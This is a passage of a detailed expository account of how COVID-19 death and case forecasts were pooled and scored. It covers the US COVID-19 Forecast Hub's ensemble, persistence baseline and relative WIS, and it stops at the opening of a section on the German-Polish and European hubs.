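Friedman and colleagues disclose that members of IHME's own forecasting team carried out the comparison, which assessed IHME's model alongside competing models. Murray was an author, as was Emmanuela Gakidou, who had defended the May revision.

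There is no sign that the team rigged the comparison. They published their code, the collected forecasts and the death counts, so anyone can recalculate the scores, and they reported results in which IHME came second. Open code does not rule out bias, however, because the team made the influential decisions before running any code. They reported errors in cumulative rather than weekly deaths in the main text, although they also published the weekly errors. They used medians, which a few very large misses barely affect, and required models to cover at least five countries, which excluded those built only for the United States. Each choice has a reasonable justification, and outsiders can use the published material to test others. But the ranking did not include a persistence forecast, so IHME's 9.4% error places it near the top of the seven models without showing whether any of them was worth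 using.

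## The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub and its pooled death forecasts

From May 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub included a persistence baseline, which IHME's comparison of global models lacked. The hub's organisers scored IHME's forecasts and those of more than two dozen other models against this baseline. The teams had submitted nearly all of those forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

### From influenza to COVID-19

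Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, led the laboratory that ran the hub. The Reich Lab had worked with CDC since 2015 on FluSight, the agency's seasonal influenza forecasting contests. In September 2019 the lab became one of two CDC-funded influenza forecasting centres, according to the hub's website. When UMass Amherst announced the hub in April 2020, Reich described it as a copy of the system the lab had built for influenza.

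In those contests, and in others on Ebola and dengue, combining models consistently gave steadier forecasts than any single model. But COVID-19 forecasters had only a few weeks of data to learn from, compared with about 20 years of surveillance records for influenza.

Reich (2021), in *The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, a talk for the organisers of a European hub, described the project's rapid growth. The team created the online repository on 5 April 2020. The CDC's website showed the first forecasts, from three teams, on 13 April and the first pooled forecast, from six teams, on 27 April. Twenty teams were taking part by 4 June, and the hub received 53 models in the first week of August. During the first month, hub staff copied forecasts from the teams' own websites and converted them to a common format. From May the teams had to do this themselves, according to Cramer and colleagues' dataset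 paper.

IHME was among the first five groups, along with Columbia University, Northeastern University, Imperial College London and Los Alamos. Reich said at the time that none of their models was adequate on its own to drive policy. He said some were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and the truth probably lay in the middle. This reasoning works if the models err in different directions, but if most of them are wrong in the same direction, the middle forecast is too.

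### One weekly cycle

Any team could take part, using any method and data. Each team uploaded a data file with one number per row to the hub's repository. For example, a row might contain the forecast that Ohio had a 75% chance of reporting no more than 180 deaths in the week ending 17 October. A complete death forecast needed a value at each of 23 probability levels: 1%, 2.5%, every multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%, 97.5% and 99%. A team forecasting deaths for 50 states at four weekly horizons therefore had to submit 4,600 numbers a week.

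Automatic checks then rejected the file if the team had created it more than two days earlier, if it used probability levels other than the required ones, or if it contained negative deaths or quantiles in the wrong order. The hub did not require forecasters to have a background in epidemiology. It also did not reject forecasts for looking implausible, so a file would pass even if a software bug had multiplied all of the team's forecasts by ten.

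Each team named one "primary" model, and only primary models counted in the hub's evaluations. A team could also enter a "secondary" model in the pool if its method differed substantially from the primary model's.

Forecasts were due by 6 p.m. Eastern time on Monday. A member of the hub's staff then started a program that pooled them in about half an hour, and people looked over the plots before releasing them. The pooled forecast appeared on the hub's website on Tuesday morning. A summary typically reached CDC's forecasting page on Wednesday or Thursday, according to an August report (COVID-19 Forecast Hub, 2020).

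The organisers pooled 31 models for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2020) report of 27 July. Their best estimates were between 6,900 and 7,500 deaths nationally in each of the next four weeks, with a 95% interval of 4,661 to 11,198 for the last week, ending 22 August. They added that the models' forecasts had broadly agreed for the previous month or so, but were now quite different because of a recent surge in cases.

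Some people used the pooled forecasts to make decisions. Reich recounts that a university delayed opening 23 campuses in December 2020 after its president looked at the forecasts with an epidemiologist on the faculty.

### From the mean to the median

The hub pooled forecasts one quantile at a time. To get the pooled 75% quantile for Ohio next week, it collected every model's 75% quantile for Ohio next week and combined them with equal weights. It did the same at the other 22 levels. With M models, whose quantiles at level τ are q₁(τ) to q_M(τ), the two methods it used were

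mean: Q(τ) = [q₁(τ) + … + q_M(τ)] / M  
median: Q(τ) = the middle value of q₁(τ), …, q_M(τ)

The hub at first used the mean to pool forecasts, including those of weekly new deaths, which it began pooling in the week ending 6 June 2020. It switched to the median with the forecasts due on Monday 27 July. Cramer and colleagues date the change to the week ending 25 July because the hub labelled each round by the last full week before the deadline.

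An example with three models shows why the hub switched from the mean to the median. If the models' median forecasts for a state are 100, 110 and 400 deaths, their mean is 203, which is not close to any of the three, while their median is 110. If a worsening bug in the third model raises its forecast to 4,000, the mean rises to 1,403 and the median stays at 110.

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) describe a case from Ohio in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. The data available on 15 February 2021 contained a large spike in deaths. A week later, the data providers had spread those deaths over earlier dates. Forecasts made from the uncorrected data differed by orders of magnitude. The mean and the median scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean failed badly in weeks like this. The case illustrates the hub's decision to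 switch from the mean to the median but did not prompt it, since the hub had switched seven months earlier.

A drawback of the median is that if only the team that forecast 400 deaths correctly anticipated a wave, the pooled forecast hardly reflects that team's warning. Ray and colleagues also found that median pooling generally gave somewhat lower forecasts than mean pooling.

With either method, disagreement between models does not by itself make the pooled interval wider. Suppose one model's 95% interval is 80 to 120 and another's is 180 to 220. Averaging the endpoints gives 130 to 170, which is as narrow as each original and may contain neither team's best guess. Averaging the probabilities would give an interval from about 80 to about 220. Ray and colleagues found that the pooled interval's width usually ranked near the middle of the individual models' widths. If most teams are overconfident,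 the pooled forecast will tend to be overconfident too.

The hub later tried weighting models by their past scores and adopted such weights for its death forecasts in November 2021, after the period that Cramer and colleagues evaluated.

### How the baseline worked

The hub's program used past weekly changes to produce a range centred on the latest count. Suppose a state reported 100, 120, 110 and 140 deaths in four successive weeks. The changes are +20, −10 and +30. The program also used each change with its sign reversed, and applied all six to the latest count, so the possible outcomes for next week are 110, 120, 130, 150, 160 and 170. For two weeks ahead, it added two such changes, which widened the range to between 80 and 200. It replaced any negative value with zero.

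The baseline counts every change once as a rise and once as a fall, so it never predicts a trend. Deaths in the example have risen by 40% in three weeks, but the baseline still gives a fall the same probability as a rise. A forecaster who can tell when a trend will continue should beat it.

The baseline also makes no correction for reporting errors. If a state reports a backlog of old deaths, the baseline predicts equally high counts for the next four weeks. Cramer and colleagues found that its largest errors tended to follow such reports, while most other models handled them adequately. Ignoring obvious reporting errors does not seem to have been enough to beat the baseline, however, since CEID-Walk, a similar persistence model with a simple correction for outliers, scored no better overall.

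### Relative WIS, with an example

The hub adjusted for weeks teams missed by calculating relative WIS, which compares models in pairs using only the forecasts both made. The invented scores below show how it works (lower is better).

| | Quiet week | Surge week | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Model A | 8 | 30 | 19 |
| Model B | 9 | no forecast | 9 |

Model B has the best average only because it sat out the surge. In the one week that both models forecast, A did better.

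The first step is to divide each model's average by every other model's average over the weeks they share. A's ratios are 19/30 = 0.63 against the baseline and 8/9 = 0.89 against B. B's ratios are 9/10 = 0.90 against the baseline and 9/8 = 1.13 against A. The baseline's ratios are 1.58 against A and 1.11 against B.

The next step is to take the geometric mean of each model's ratios. In the formula that Ray and colleagues give, each model also has a ratio of 1 with itself, so with M models

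θ = (product of the model's M ratios)^(1/M)  
relative WIS = θ of the model / θ of the baseline

θ is then 0.83 for A, 1.00 for B and 1.21 for the baseline. Dividing by the baseline's 1.21 gives a relative WIS of 0.68 for A and 0.83 for B, so A now scores better than B.

B's score of 0.83 is better than the 0.90 it got from direct comparison with the baseline. B was almost as good as A in the quiet week, and A beat the baseline easily in the surge, so the method gives B some credit for a surge it never forecast. That credit is a reasonable guess. When no forecasts are missing, the procedure involves no guessing and reduces to a model's average WIS divided by the baseline's.

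### The results over 79 weeks

Cramer and colleagues evaluated the death forecasts that teams submitted over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. To qualify, a weekly submission had to come from a primary model, cover at least 25 of 51 locations (the states and the nation), include every horizon from one to four weeks, and give all 23 quantiles. A model needed qualifying submissions in at least 47 weeks. Twenty-eight models met this requirement, including the hub's own baseline and ensemble.

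The main scores are averages over the 50 states. National death counts are so large that errors in them would swamp the average, and territories with almost no deaths would flatter any model that covered them. These are ten of the 28 entries:

| Entry | Relative WIS | 95% coverage | 50% coverage | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
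| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| SIKJalpha (University of Southern California) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Los Alamos | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Delphi (MIT) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.01 |
| Hub baseline | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 1.21 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 2.74 |

The ensemble's score of 0.61 means that its error was on average 39% lower than the baseline's, after adjusting for missing forecasts. Of the 28 entries, 18 scored below 1. Excluding the hub's own ensemble and baseline, nine of 26 models scored 1 or above, so they were no more accurate than the baseline, which assumes that the coming month will look like the past week.

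The ensemble scored only slightly better than the next two models, UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm. UMass-MechBayes came from the hub's own university and combined a compartmental model with explicit assumptions about noise in the reported counts. Dean Karlen, a physicist at the University of Victoria in Canada, built Karlen-pypm. Cramer and colleagues acknowledge that forecast errors are correlated across places and weeks, which makes rigorous comparisons between models difficult. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is therefore weak evidence that pooling beat the best single model. But nobody knew in the spring of 2020 which two models would turn out best, and people who followed the ensemble got a score as good as theirs without having to choose.

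IHME's entry ranked twelfth. Its relative WIS of 0.79 means it was clearly better than persistence on average, which IHME's own comparison could not establish. However, its 95% intervals missed 41% of outcomes instead of the expected 5%, and its 50% intervals missed 75%. Chin and colleagues had found miss rates between 26% and 47% for IHME's daily forecasts for New York in the spring of 2020. The targets differ, but IHME's forecasts evidently remained overconfident after it dropped its bell-curve model.

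Reich's slides from February 2021 list IHME's entry as "IHME-CurveFit", although IHME had abandoned curve fitting in May 2020. This is almost certainly the entry that Cramer and colleagues call IHME-SEIR, because each team had only one primary model. Its relative WIS improved from 0.90 in February 2021 to 0.79 by the end of the longer evaluation, while its 95% coverage fell from 0.68 to 0.59.

Five of the seven models in IHME's global comparison appear among the 28. SIKJalpha ranked first on the hub's scores, IHME second and Los Alamos third. Delphi was about as good as persistence, and the UCLA model was much worse. SIKJalpha and IHME had also led IHME's comparison at 12 weeks, so the hub's evaluation supports that part of the ranking, using a different score and independent judges. Gu's model is absent because Gu stopped forecasting in the autumn of 2020, well short of 47 weeks. It had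 been one of the better models, placing fourth of 23 for consistency of rank in Reich's slides.

An overconfident model can still get a good weighted interval score (WIS), as SIKJalpha and IHME did. The penalty is small when the outcome falls just outside a narrow interval, and both models' central forecasts were much more accurate than the baseline's. Both models would probably have scored even better with wider intervals.

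The last row of the table shows the opposite case. The epiforecasts ensemble, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, had better coverage than most of its competitors but the worst relative WIS of all. A few enormous forecasts probably account for this, since coverage counts a miss by ten deaths the same as a miss by ten thousand. Under mean pooling, those forecasts would have directly affected the Hub's ensemble.

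Of the 28 entries, only the ensemble had coverage within five percentage points of the target for both its 50% and its 95% intervals. The models' intervals were generally too narrow, and the models incurred larger penalties for forecasting too few deaths than for forecasting too many.

### Seldom the best, usually near the top

An average can hide how a model does from one forecast to the next, so Cramer and colleagues also ranked the models separately for each combination of place, week and horizon. If n models forecast the same outcome and a model comes r-th, its standardized rank is

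1 − (r − 1)/(n − 1)

The best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A model ranked third of 21 gets 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. If all the models were equally good, each model's ranks would spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1.

The ensemble was the only model to rank in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts, but it also ranked first less often than any other model. Both results follow from the way the hub built it, by taking the middle of the models' forecasts. The middle forecast is rarely among the furthest from the outcome, but it is also rarely the closest, because a model on one side is usually nearer.

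Every model was the best at some point, including those with poor average scores. Some, such as JHUAPL-Bucky from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, tended to rank near either the top or the bottom. Their prediction intervals were too narrow, so they scored very well when the forecast was right and very badly when it was wrong. A health department that picked such a model after a good month could easily get poor forecasts the next.

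The ensemble was also the only model to beat the baseline in all 55 locations. Its relative WIS was about 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana and 0.5 for the nation. It was 0.9 in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands, where very few deaths left little room to improve on a persistence forecast.

### One week ahead and four weeks ahead

Forecasts got worse with distance, but persistence got worse faster:

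| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's average WIS | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Models with a lower average WIS | 11 | 19 |
| Range of their average WIS | 24.9 to 34.3 | 39.9 to 65.2 |

Most of the models were no better at forecasting deaths one week ahead than a baseline that repeated the latest count. The lowest average error was about 30% below the baseline's at one week and 43% below it at four. Last week's deaths are a good guide to next week's, which leaves little room to improve on the baseline at one week. Over four weeks a wave can grow or recede substantially, and recent case counts can help predict which will happen.

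In absolute terms, four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. CDC staff limited the pooled forecasts to four weeks because they judged that forecasts would still be useful and reasonably reliable that far ahead. A few teams went further, including two that forecast all 50 states 20 weeks ahead. Those two teams' average WIS was 2.9 to 4 times as high at 20 weeks as at one week. Most of the increase came from penalties for forecasting too few deaths, because the forecasts did not allow enough for another wave.

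### The turning points

Cramer and colleagues looked separately at states going through severe or early waves in four periods: the South and Southwest in the summer of 2020, the upper Midwest in late autumn, Michigan during the Alpha wave of spring 2021, and most of the country during the Delta wave that summer.

In each of the selected waves, the models and the ensemble generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many once they were falling. This lag was worse in forecasts four weeks ahead than in those one week ahead. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes during these waves in North Dakota and Florida. They contained at least 95% in Louisiana and Michigan, but only because they were very wide.

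In the winter wave, many individual models outperformed the ensemble. The ensemble's four-week forecasts did worst in the week ending 5 December 2020, with an average weighted interval score (WIS) of 111.7, and 15 of the 26 other models did better that week. Its one-week forecasts did worst for the week ending 16 January 2021, when nine of 26 did better. Even so, its four-week forecasts beat the baseline in every week of the evaluation, and its one-week forecasts did so in all but three weeks.

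Reich's early argument for the middle forecast is weak near turning points, where the models tend to err in the same direction. Most of them continue the recent trend to some extent, so their median does too. Turning points should be easier to forecast for deaths than for cases, because cases usually turn first. Ray and colleagues found that the best death models could often anticipate a change of direction, but in an equally weighted median they are outnumbered by models that cannot.

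Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models on turning points alone, even though those weeks matter most to hospitals. A model that predicted a surge every week would score well on a test made up only of surges, because the test would not count its false alarms. Cramer and colleagues chose their examples after the fact, so the examples show that the ensemble lagged but are not a fair basis for ranking models.

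### Changing models, missing weeks and revised counts

Some teams rebuilt their models during the 79 weeks scored, and the ensemble changed as more teams joined. Cramer and colleagues had four models to screen at the start of the period and an average of about 41 a week in the first ten months of 2021. The ensemble's score of 0.61 therefore reflects the practice of pooling whatever forecasts arrived, not the performance of one fixed model.

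The models submitted different numbers of forecasts. IHME made 11,116 of the scored state forecasts, about 72% as many as the baseline, and SIKJalpha made about 62% as many. Relative WIS adjusts for these differences only indirectly, as Model B showed. Cramer and colleagues tried stricter and looser entry rules and found that the rankings hardly changed. But the rule itself favours models that kept submitting, so a model that was excellent for 40 weeks and then lost its funding would not appear.

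Teams submitted or corrected 6% of the forecasts more than 24 hours after the deadline. They had to declare that they were fixing a bug and had used only data available before the deadline, and Cramer and colleagues then scored the corrected version. From January 2021, the hub stopped accepting forecasts that were late for other reasons.

The death counts used to score the forecasts also changed. According to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2020) report of 3 August, several states had just changed how they reported probable deaths, and in Texas this added more than 600 deaths to the ground truth at once. Epidemic models could not have predicted this jump. The evaluation used the Johns Hopkins counts as they stood on 16 November 2021, so it scored forecasts partly against revisions made after teams had submitted them. Ray and colleagues warn that switching between original and revised counts can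 dramatically change models' relative performance. In the mortality evaluation, however, leaving out individual outliers and revised counts did not change the rankings much.

The hub's organisers evaluated their own ensemble, much as IHME's team had evaluated its own model. They published all the forecasts and the code, and outsiders have used the data. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, tested 22 individual models and the hub's ensemble on four-week forecasts for 2021. They objected that the hub had compared models on different sets of forecasts, so they kept only outcomes that every model had predicted. This removed the need to adjust for these differences, but it discarded 41% of the 2,666 usable outcomes, leaving 1,572.

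Colonna and colleagues agreed that the ensemble performed well, but they found that most models did worse than the baseline, whereas most did better in the hub's evaluation. The scoring method probably explains part of the difference. They used a method from the study of expert judgement that gives most weight to calibration, which is whether outcomes fall between a model's quantiles as often as they should, and much less to narrow intervals. The baseline does well on calibration. In the hub's own figures, only three of the other 27 entries had higher 95% coverage. A model with sharper but overconfident forecasts can beat the baseline on WIS and do worse on calibration. Which matters more depends on whether the user needs a best guess or a dependable worst case.

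Neither evaluation can show why some models forecast better than others. Of the seven individual models with a relative WIS of 0.75 or less, four used information beyond reported cases, hospitalisations and deaths, such as mobile-phone movement data or demographics. Almost the same proportion of the entries that beat the baseline did so too (ten of 18). In *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models*, Yogurtcu, Rodriguez Messan and colleagues (2021) sorted 63 of the hub's models by type, scored their national forecasts with a version of the logarithmic score, and found that no type was consistently ahead of the others.

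Mobility data and model type may still matter. A team that used mobility data also differed from its competitors in its equations, its treatment of reporting errors and the care it took with each Monday's forecast, and any of these could hide the effect of the data or be mistaken for it. To isolate that effect, a team would have to run the same model with and without the data over the same weeks. The hub needed working forecasts every week and did not collect such experiments.

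## The US hub's case forecasts, from the nation down to counties

In July 2020 the US hub began collecting forecasts of weekly reported cases for the nation, the states and all 3,143 counties. CDC first published the pooled forecasts on 6 August. Because cases rise before deaths, good case forecasts would give officials more time to act and, at the county level, help them decide where. Lopez and colleagues mention in their 2023 preprint that vaccine researchers used the county forecasts to help choose trial sites.

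Case forecasts turned out to be much less reliable than the hub's death forecasts, and CDC stopped publishing them after 17 months.

### Thousands of counties and no early signal

The hub asked for seven quantiles instead of 23, which cut the weekly submission from 289,156 numbers to 88,004 for a team that forecast every county at four weekly horizons. The seven quantiles (2.5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 97.5%) give a median and the 50%, 80% and 95% prediction intervals.

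The harder problem was that case forecasters had no early signal comparable to the case counts that help to predict deaths. Some teams looked for substitutes. Lopez and colleagues cite earlier work in which internet searches, medical claims and online surveys improved case forecasts modestly, while studies of wastewater had mixed results. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who led the hub and the other CDC-funded forecasting centre, at Carnegie Mellon University, found that these digital signals helped most when cases were stable and often stopped helping when cases rose quickly, which is when officials most needed the improvement.

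Future cases also depend on how people behave, but only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that social distancing or similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

### The 9.7 million forecasts

Sixty-seven teams submitted almost 15 million case forecasts for one to four weeks ahead between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021. To qualify for the evaluation, a team had to provide all seven quantiles at all four horizons in at least half of the weeks. It also had to cover at least 50 states or territories for the state analysis, and at least 75% of the counties in each of five population groups for the county analysis.

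| Scale | Sets of forecasts that qualified | Forecasts scored |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 22 | 5,136 |
| States, Washington DC and two territories | 23 | 280,132 |
| Counties | 15 | 9,415,460 |

In their abstract, Lopez and colleagues call all 9.7 million forecasts "state-level", but 97% were for counties. The total makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because forecasts for neighbouring counties in the same week tend to be right or wrong together, and the whole period contains only a few national waves.

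Health departments also later revised at least one day's case count in 17% of the state-weeks that Lopez and colleagues checked. Florida reported no cases for one week in November 2021, which they left out. The results of their main regression analysis hardly changed when they repeated it without the revised weeks, and then without outliers.

### Seven models beat the baseline

Seven models beat the hub's persistence baseline on relative weighted interval score (WIS) at state level, and 11 did at national level. Six models beat it at both levels: LNQ-ens1, the hub's ensemble, SIKJalpha from the University of Southern California, and the entries from Los Alamos, Microsoft and Columbia University.

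Lopez and colleagues write that 23 sets of forecasts qualified at state level, but later that "seven of 22" beat the baseline. They don't explain the difference, which is also in the preprint. The 23 probably include the baseline itself, leaving 22 models that could beat it. If so, the national count of 22 would also include the baseline, and the national result would be 11 of 21. They may instead have repeated the national count of 22 by mistake. Either way, about 30% of the models beat the baseline at state level.

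A more serious inconsistency is in the abstract, which states that "most" case forecasts outperformed the baseline. This is clearly wrong for the states and at best barely true for the nation. According to the discussion, few case forecasts outperformed the baseline, whereas most death models did.

Most teams were also overconfident. Only LNQ-ens1's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every scale, and the lowest coverage for 95% intervals was 23%. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any scale.

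*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different score. It averaged the percentage errors of the models' single-number forecasts of national cases four weeks ahead. About two-thirds of the models did worse than a static forecast, whose average error was 48%, and about one-third did worse than a straight-line continuation of the recent trend, whose average error was 54%. Roughly a third of the models therefore had average errors between those two figures.

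The results varied a good deal from wave to wave:

| Period | Error of the static forecast | Models that beat both simple forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| July to August 2020 | 31% | 4 |
| September 2020 to mid-February 2021 | 37% | 13 |
| Mid-February to late July 2021 | 74% | 32 |
| Late July 2021 to mid-January 2022 | 47% | 17 |

The study is less useful for ranking individual models. A model qualified for a period if it had forecasts for at least a quarter of the dates, and Chharia and colleagues did not adjust for which dates it had missed. The best score for the winter of 2020–21, an average error of 5%, may partly reflect that the model forecast easier weeks. Percentage errors also become very large when the true count is small, as it was in June 2021.

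### One week ahead and four weeks ahead

The hub's ensemble beat the case baseline on average at every horizon, but by less at longer horizons. Reich and colleagues found that its advantage for deaths grew with the horizon, from 33% less error than the baseline one week ahead to 47% less four weeks ahead.

The lag between infection and death probably explains the difference, which also appears in interval coverage. One week ahead, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained about 90% of outcomes for both cases and deaths. Four weeks ahead, they still contained 88% of outcomes for deaths but less than 80% for cases.

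### Rising, peaking, falling and flat

Lopez and colleagues wanted to know when in an epidemic the forecasts failed. They divided each state's history into four phases using published estimates of the reproduction number, which is above 1 when infections are growing.

| Phase | Definition | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 90% probability that the reproduction number is above 1 | Too few cases |
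| Peak | Weeks between an increasing and a decreasing phase | Too few cases for most teams, too many for several |
| Decreasing | 90% probability that the reproduction number is below 1 | Too many cases |
| Nadir | Weeks between a decreasing and an increasing phase | A further fall |

Lopez and colleagues then fitted a regression for each model, adjusting for the horizon and the number of cases. Most models scored best in nadirs and at peaks and worst while cases were rising or falling. They compared every phase with the baseline's average over all four phases, so a good score in a nadir partly reflects that nadirs are easy to forecast. Only LNQ-ens1 and the hub's ensemble scored better than that average in all four phases.

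They also checked whether forecasts got the direction of change right. They counted a forecast as "increasing" if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest count, meaning the forecasting team gave at least a 75% chance of a rise. Only a minority of forecasts for the increasing phase met this standard. Forecasts that did were most common for the peak phase, when the rise was ending. The teams were mostly extrapolating trends, which were about to change by the time they were clear enough to extrapolate with confidence.

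The failures were worst at the start of big waves. In November 2020, the 95% prediction intervals for even the ensemble's one-week forecasts contained less than 50% of outcomes across the states and territories. Coverage also fell below 50% as the Delta wave grew in the summer of 2021 and as the Omicron wave grew that winter.

Some of this arises because growth phases are identified in hindsight. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will miss more than 5% of the time in weeks chosen because cases then rose. But hindsight alone can hardly explain coverage below 50% in three separate waves.

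Few models forecast both the rise and the fall of a wave well. Reich and colleagues single out Karlen-pypm, which used data on circulating variants and predicted upswings fairly accurately but often forecast far too many cases near the peak.

### How a flat forecast can win

The baseline beat most models when cases were changing fast, even though it never predicts a change. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to the baseline's wide intervals.

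Suppose a state reported 1,000 cases last week and will report 1,600 next week. The baseline forecasts 1,000, with a wide range. A second model correctly forecasts a rise, to 1,200, but with a narrow range. A third model also forecasts 1,200, but with a range as wide as the baseline's.

| | Baseline | Confident model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 50% interval | 800 to 1,200 | 1,160 to 1,240 | 1,000 to 1,400 |
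| 80% interval | 600 to 1,400 | 1,130 to 1,270 | 800 to 1,600 |
| 95% interval | 300 to 1,700 | 1,100 to 1,300 | 500 to 1,900 |
| WIS (lower is better) | 319 | 351 | 176 |

With three intervals, the WIS is the sum of four terms, for the median and the 50%, 80% and 95% intervals in that order, divided by 3.5. For the baseline this is

(300 + 500 + 280 + 35) / 3.5 = 319

and for the confident model it is

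(200 + 380 + 344 + 305) / 3.5 = 351

The confident model has a better median than the baseline and predicts the right direction, but its score is worse (higher) because the outcome is 300 cases above even its 95% interval. That interval adds 305 to the sum, while the baseline's wider one adds 35. The cautious model has the same median as the confident model and half its score.

So a model with a relative WIS above 1 can still contain some information about the trend. Some of the teams that lost to the baseline might have beaten it with the same central forecasts and wider intervals. But wider intervals would not have improved the central forecasts, and a health department can do little with a range of 500 to 1,900 cases.

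### Small counties

Local forecasts are the most useful for local decisions, but they were generally the least accurate relative to the baseline. Lopez and colleagues sorted counties into five equal groups by population, from those with fewer than 8,908 people to those with more than 93,230. For most teams, relative WIS got worse from the nation to the states and from large counties to small ones. The Los Alamos model, for example, scored better than the baseline for the nation and the states but worse in smaller counties. Three teams showed the opposite pattern. The hub's ensemble had about the same relative WIS at every scale, always below 1.

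Chance probably explains much of the general pattern. If infections are independent, a weekly count expected to be four will typically vary by about two, or 50%, while one expected to be 10,000 will vary by about 100, or 1%. In a small county, an outbreak in one nursing home can hide any trend. This randomness leaves little room to improve on the baseline, whose intervals already reflect how much the county's count has varied in the past. A model that tracks the trend and ignores the noise will do worse than the baseline. Lopez and colleagues suggest that county models may need to represent this randomness explicitly and make better use of information from neighbouring counties and the nearest city.

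Most of their county analyses used only the 628 counties in the most populous group, so the main county results give little information about rural America. *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models* covers more of it, with county forecasts from 36 teams between July 2020 and October 2022. It measured error as the average pinball loss divided by population, with adjustments for age, health and state. The square root of this loss was 6.5% higher in small-town and rural counties than in large metropolitan ones, and 2.7% higher in small and medium-sized metropolitan areas. The rural gap in the loss itself is therefore about 13%.

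The audit also found larger errors in counties with a higher percentage of Hispanic residents, but the effect size it reports cannot be right. It says error rises 21.6% with each additional percentage point of Hispanic residents, which would make errors in a half-Hispanic county thousands of times as large as in a county with no Hispanic residents. The regression almost certainly measured population shares from 0 to 1, in which case 21.6% is the estimated difference between a county with no Hispanic residents and one where everyone is Hispanic.

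### LNQ-ens1

The best forecasts of cases came from LNQ-ens1, a machine-learning ensemble by the team LockNQuay. It combined a neural network with two models built with LightGBM, a program that fits many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Every week, the team set the models' weights by hand based on how each had done the week before.

LNQ-ens1 outperformed all the other entries, including the hub's ensemble of dozens of models, on most of the measures that Lopez and colleagues used. LNQ-ens1 and the hub's ensemble were the only entries that did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory.

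The LNQ-ens1 team stopped submitting forecasts in early June 2021, before Delta took off, so how well the model would have forecast the Delta and Omicron waves is unknown. Relative WIS partly adjusts for the missing weeks, but coverage does not, so the model's average coverage leaves out two of the three waves in which other forecasts failed. It does include the other one, the winter wave of 2020–21.

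Its success is also hard to learn from. Hand-picked weights are a surprising part of a successful forecast, since Ray and colleagues found that some of the hub's models went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks. Perhaps the team had good judgement, or perhaps one of the three models was so good that the weights hardly mattered. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the advantage came from a particular model, a dataset, the weighting or something else, because the hub required only a short description of each method. Combining models cannot fully explain it, since several other ensembles did worse. Lopez and colleagues recommend ablation tests, in which researchers remove one component at a time and rerun the forecasts on past data.

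### CDC stops publishing

The hub's leaders cut the official case forecast from four weeks ahead to two on 6 September 2021, and to one on 27 September, without having set criteria in advance. Reich and colleagues later looked at the results and settled on an informal rule that a forecast was fit to publish only if the coverage of its 95% intervals never stayed below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. Repeated runs of low coverage over several waves point to a fault in the forecasts, but a single bad week proves little, because states tend to surge together and one surprise can put most states' case counts outside their intervals at once.

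The hub kept producing the longer forecasts for research. Each week, CDC used its own rules to decide how far ahead to publish, so it could still show four-week case forecasts after the hub dropped them from its official ensemble.

The last ensemble forecasts that CDC posted, in December 2021 as Omicron arrived, had the worst average WIS of the evaluation at every scale. Reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at all four horizons, including one week ahead. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts that month. HHS, its parent department, explained in a January notice, *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), that the forecasts had shown low reliability at all four horizons and that summaries would resume only after "sustained improvements in performance", but they never resumed.

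In the last week of December 2021, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2021) was still combining teams' case forecasts for counties, states and the nation. It stopped accepting case forecasts in February 2023. CDC ended its weekly death forecasts in March 2023, and its *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2023) warned that even the ensembles had not reliably predicted rapid changes in cases, hospitalisations or deaths.

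Lopez and colleagues advise against relying on case forecasts alone, but think they can still help alongside reported cases, hospitalisations and deaths, and estimates of the current reproduction number. They consider death forecasts more reliable but less useful for responding quickly to an outbreak, because deaths lag behind cases.

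## The German-Polish and European hubs: how many models to pool and how to weight them

The US hub had dozens of models to pool. Two hubs in Europe adopted much of its format but had far fewer models. The German and Polish COVID-19 Forecast Hub, run from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, began in June 2020 and pooled about seven models in a typical week. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub largely absorbed it in the spring of 2021. The European hub's contributors were spread over 32 countries, so some of its pooled forecasts combined only a handful of models. The two hubs' records help show how many models a pooled forecast needs and whether better models should get more weight.

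### A study registered in advance

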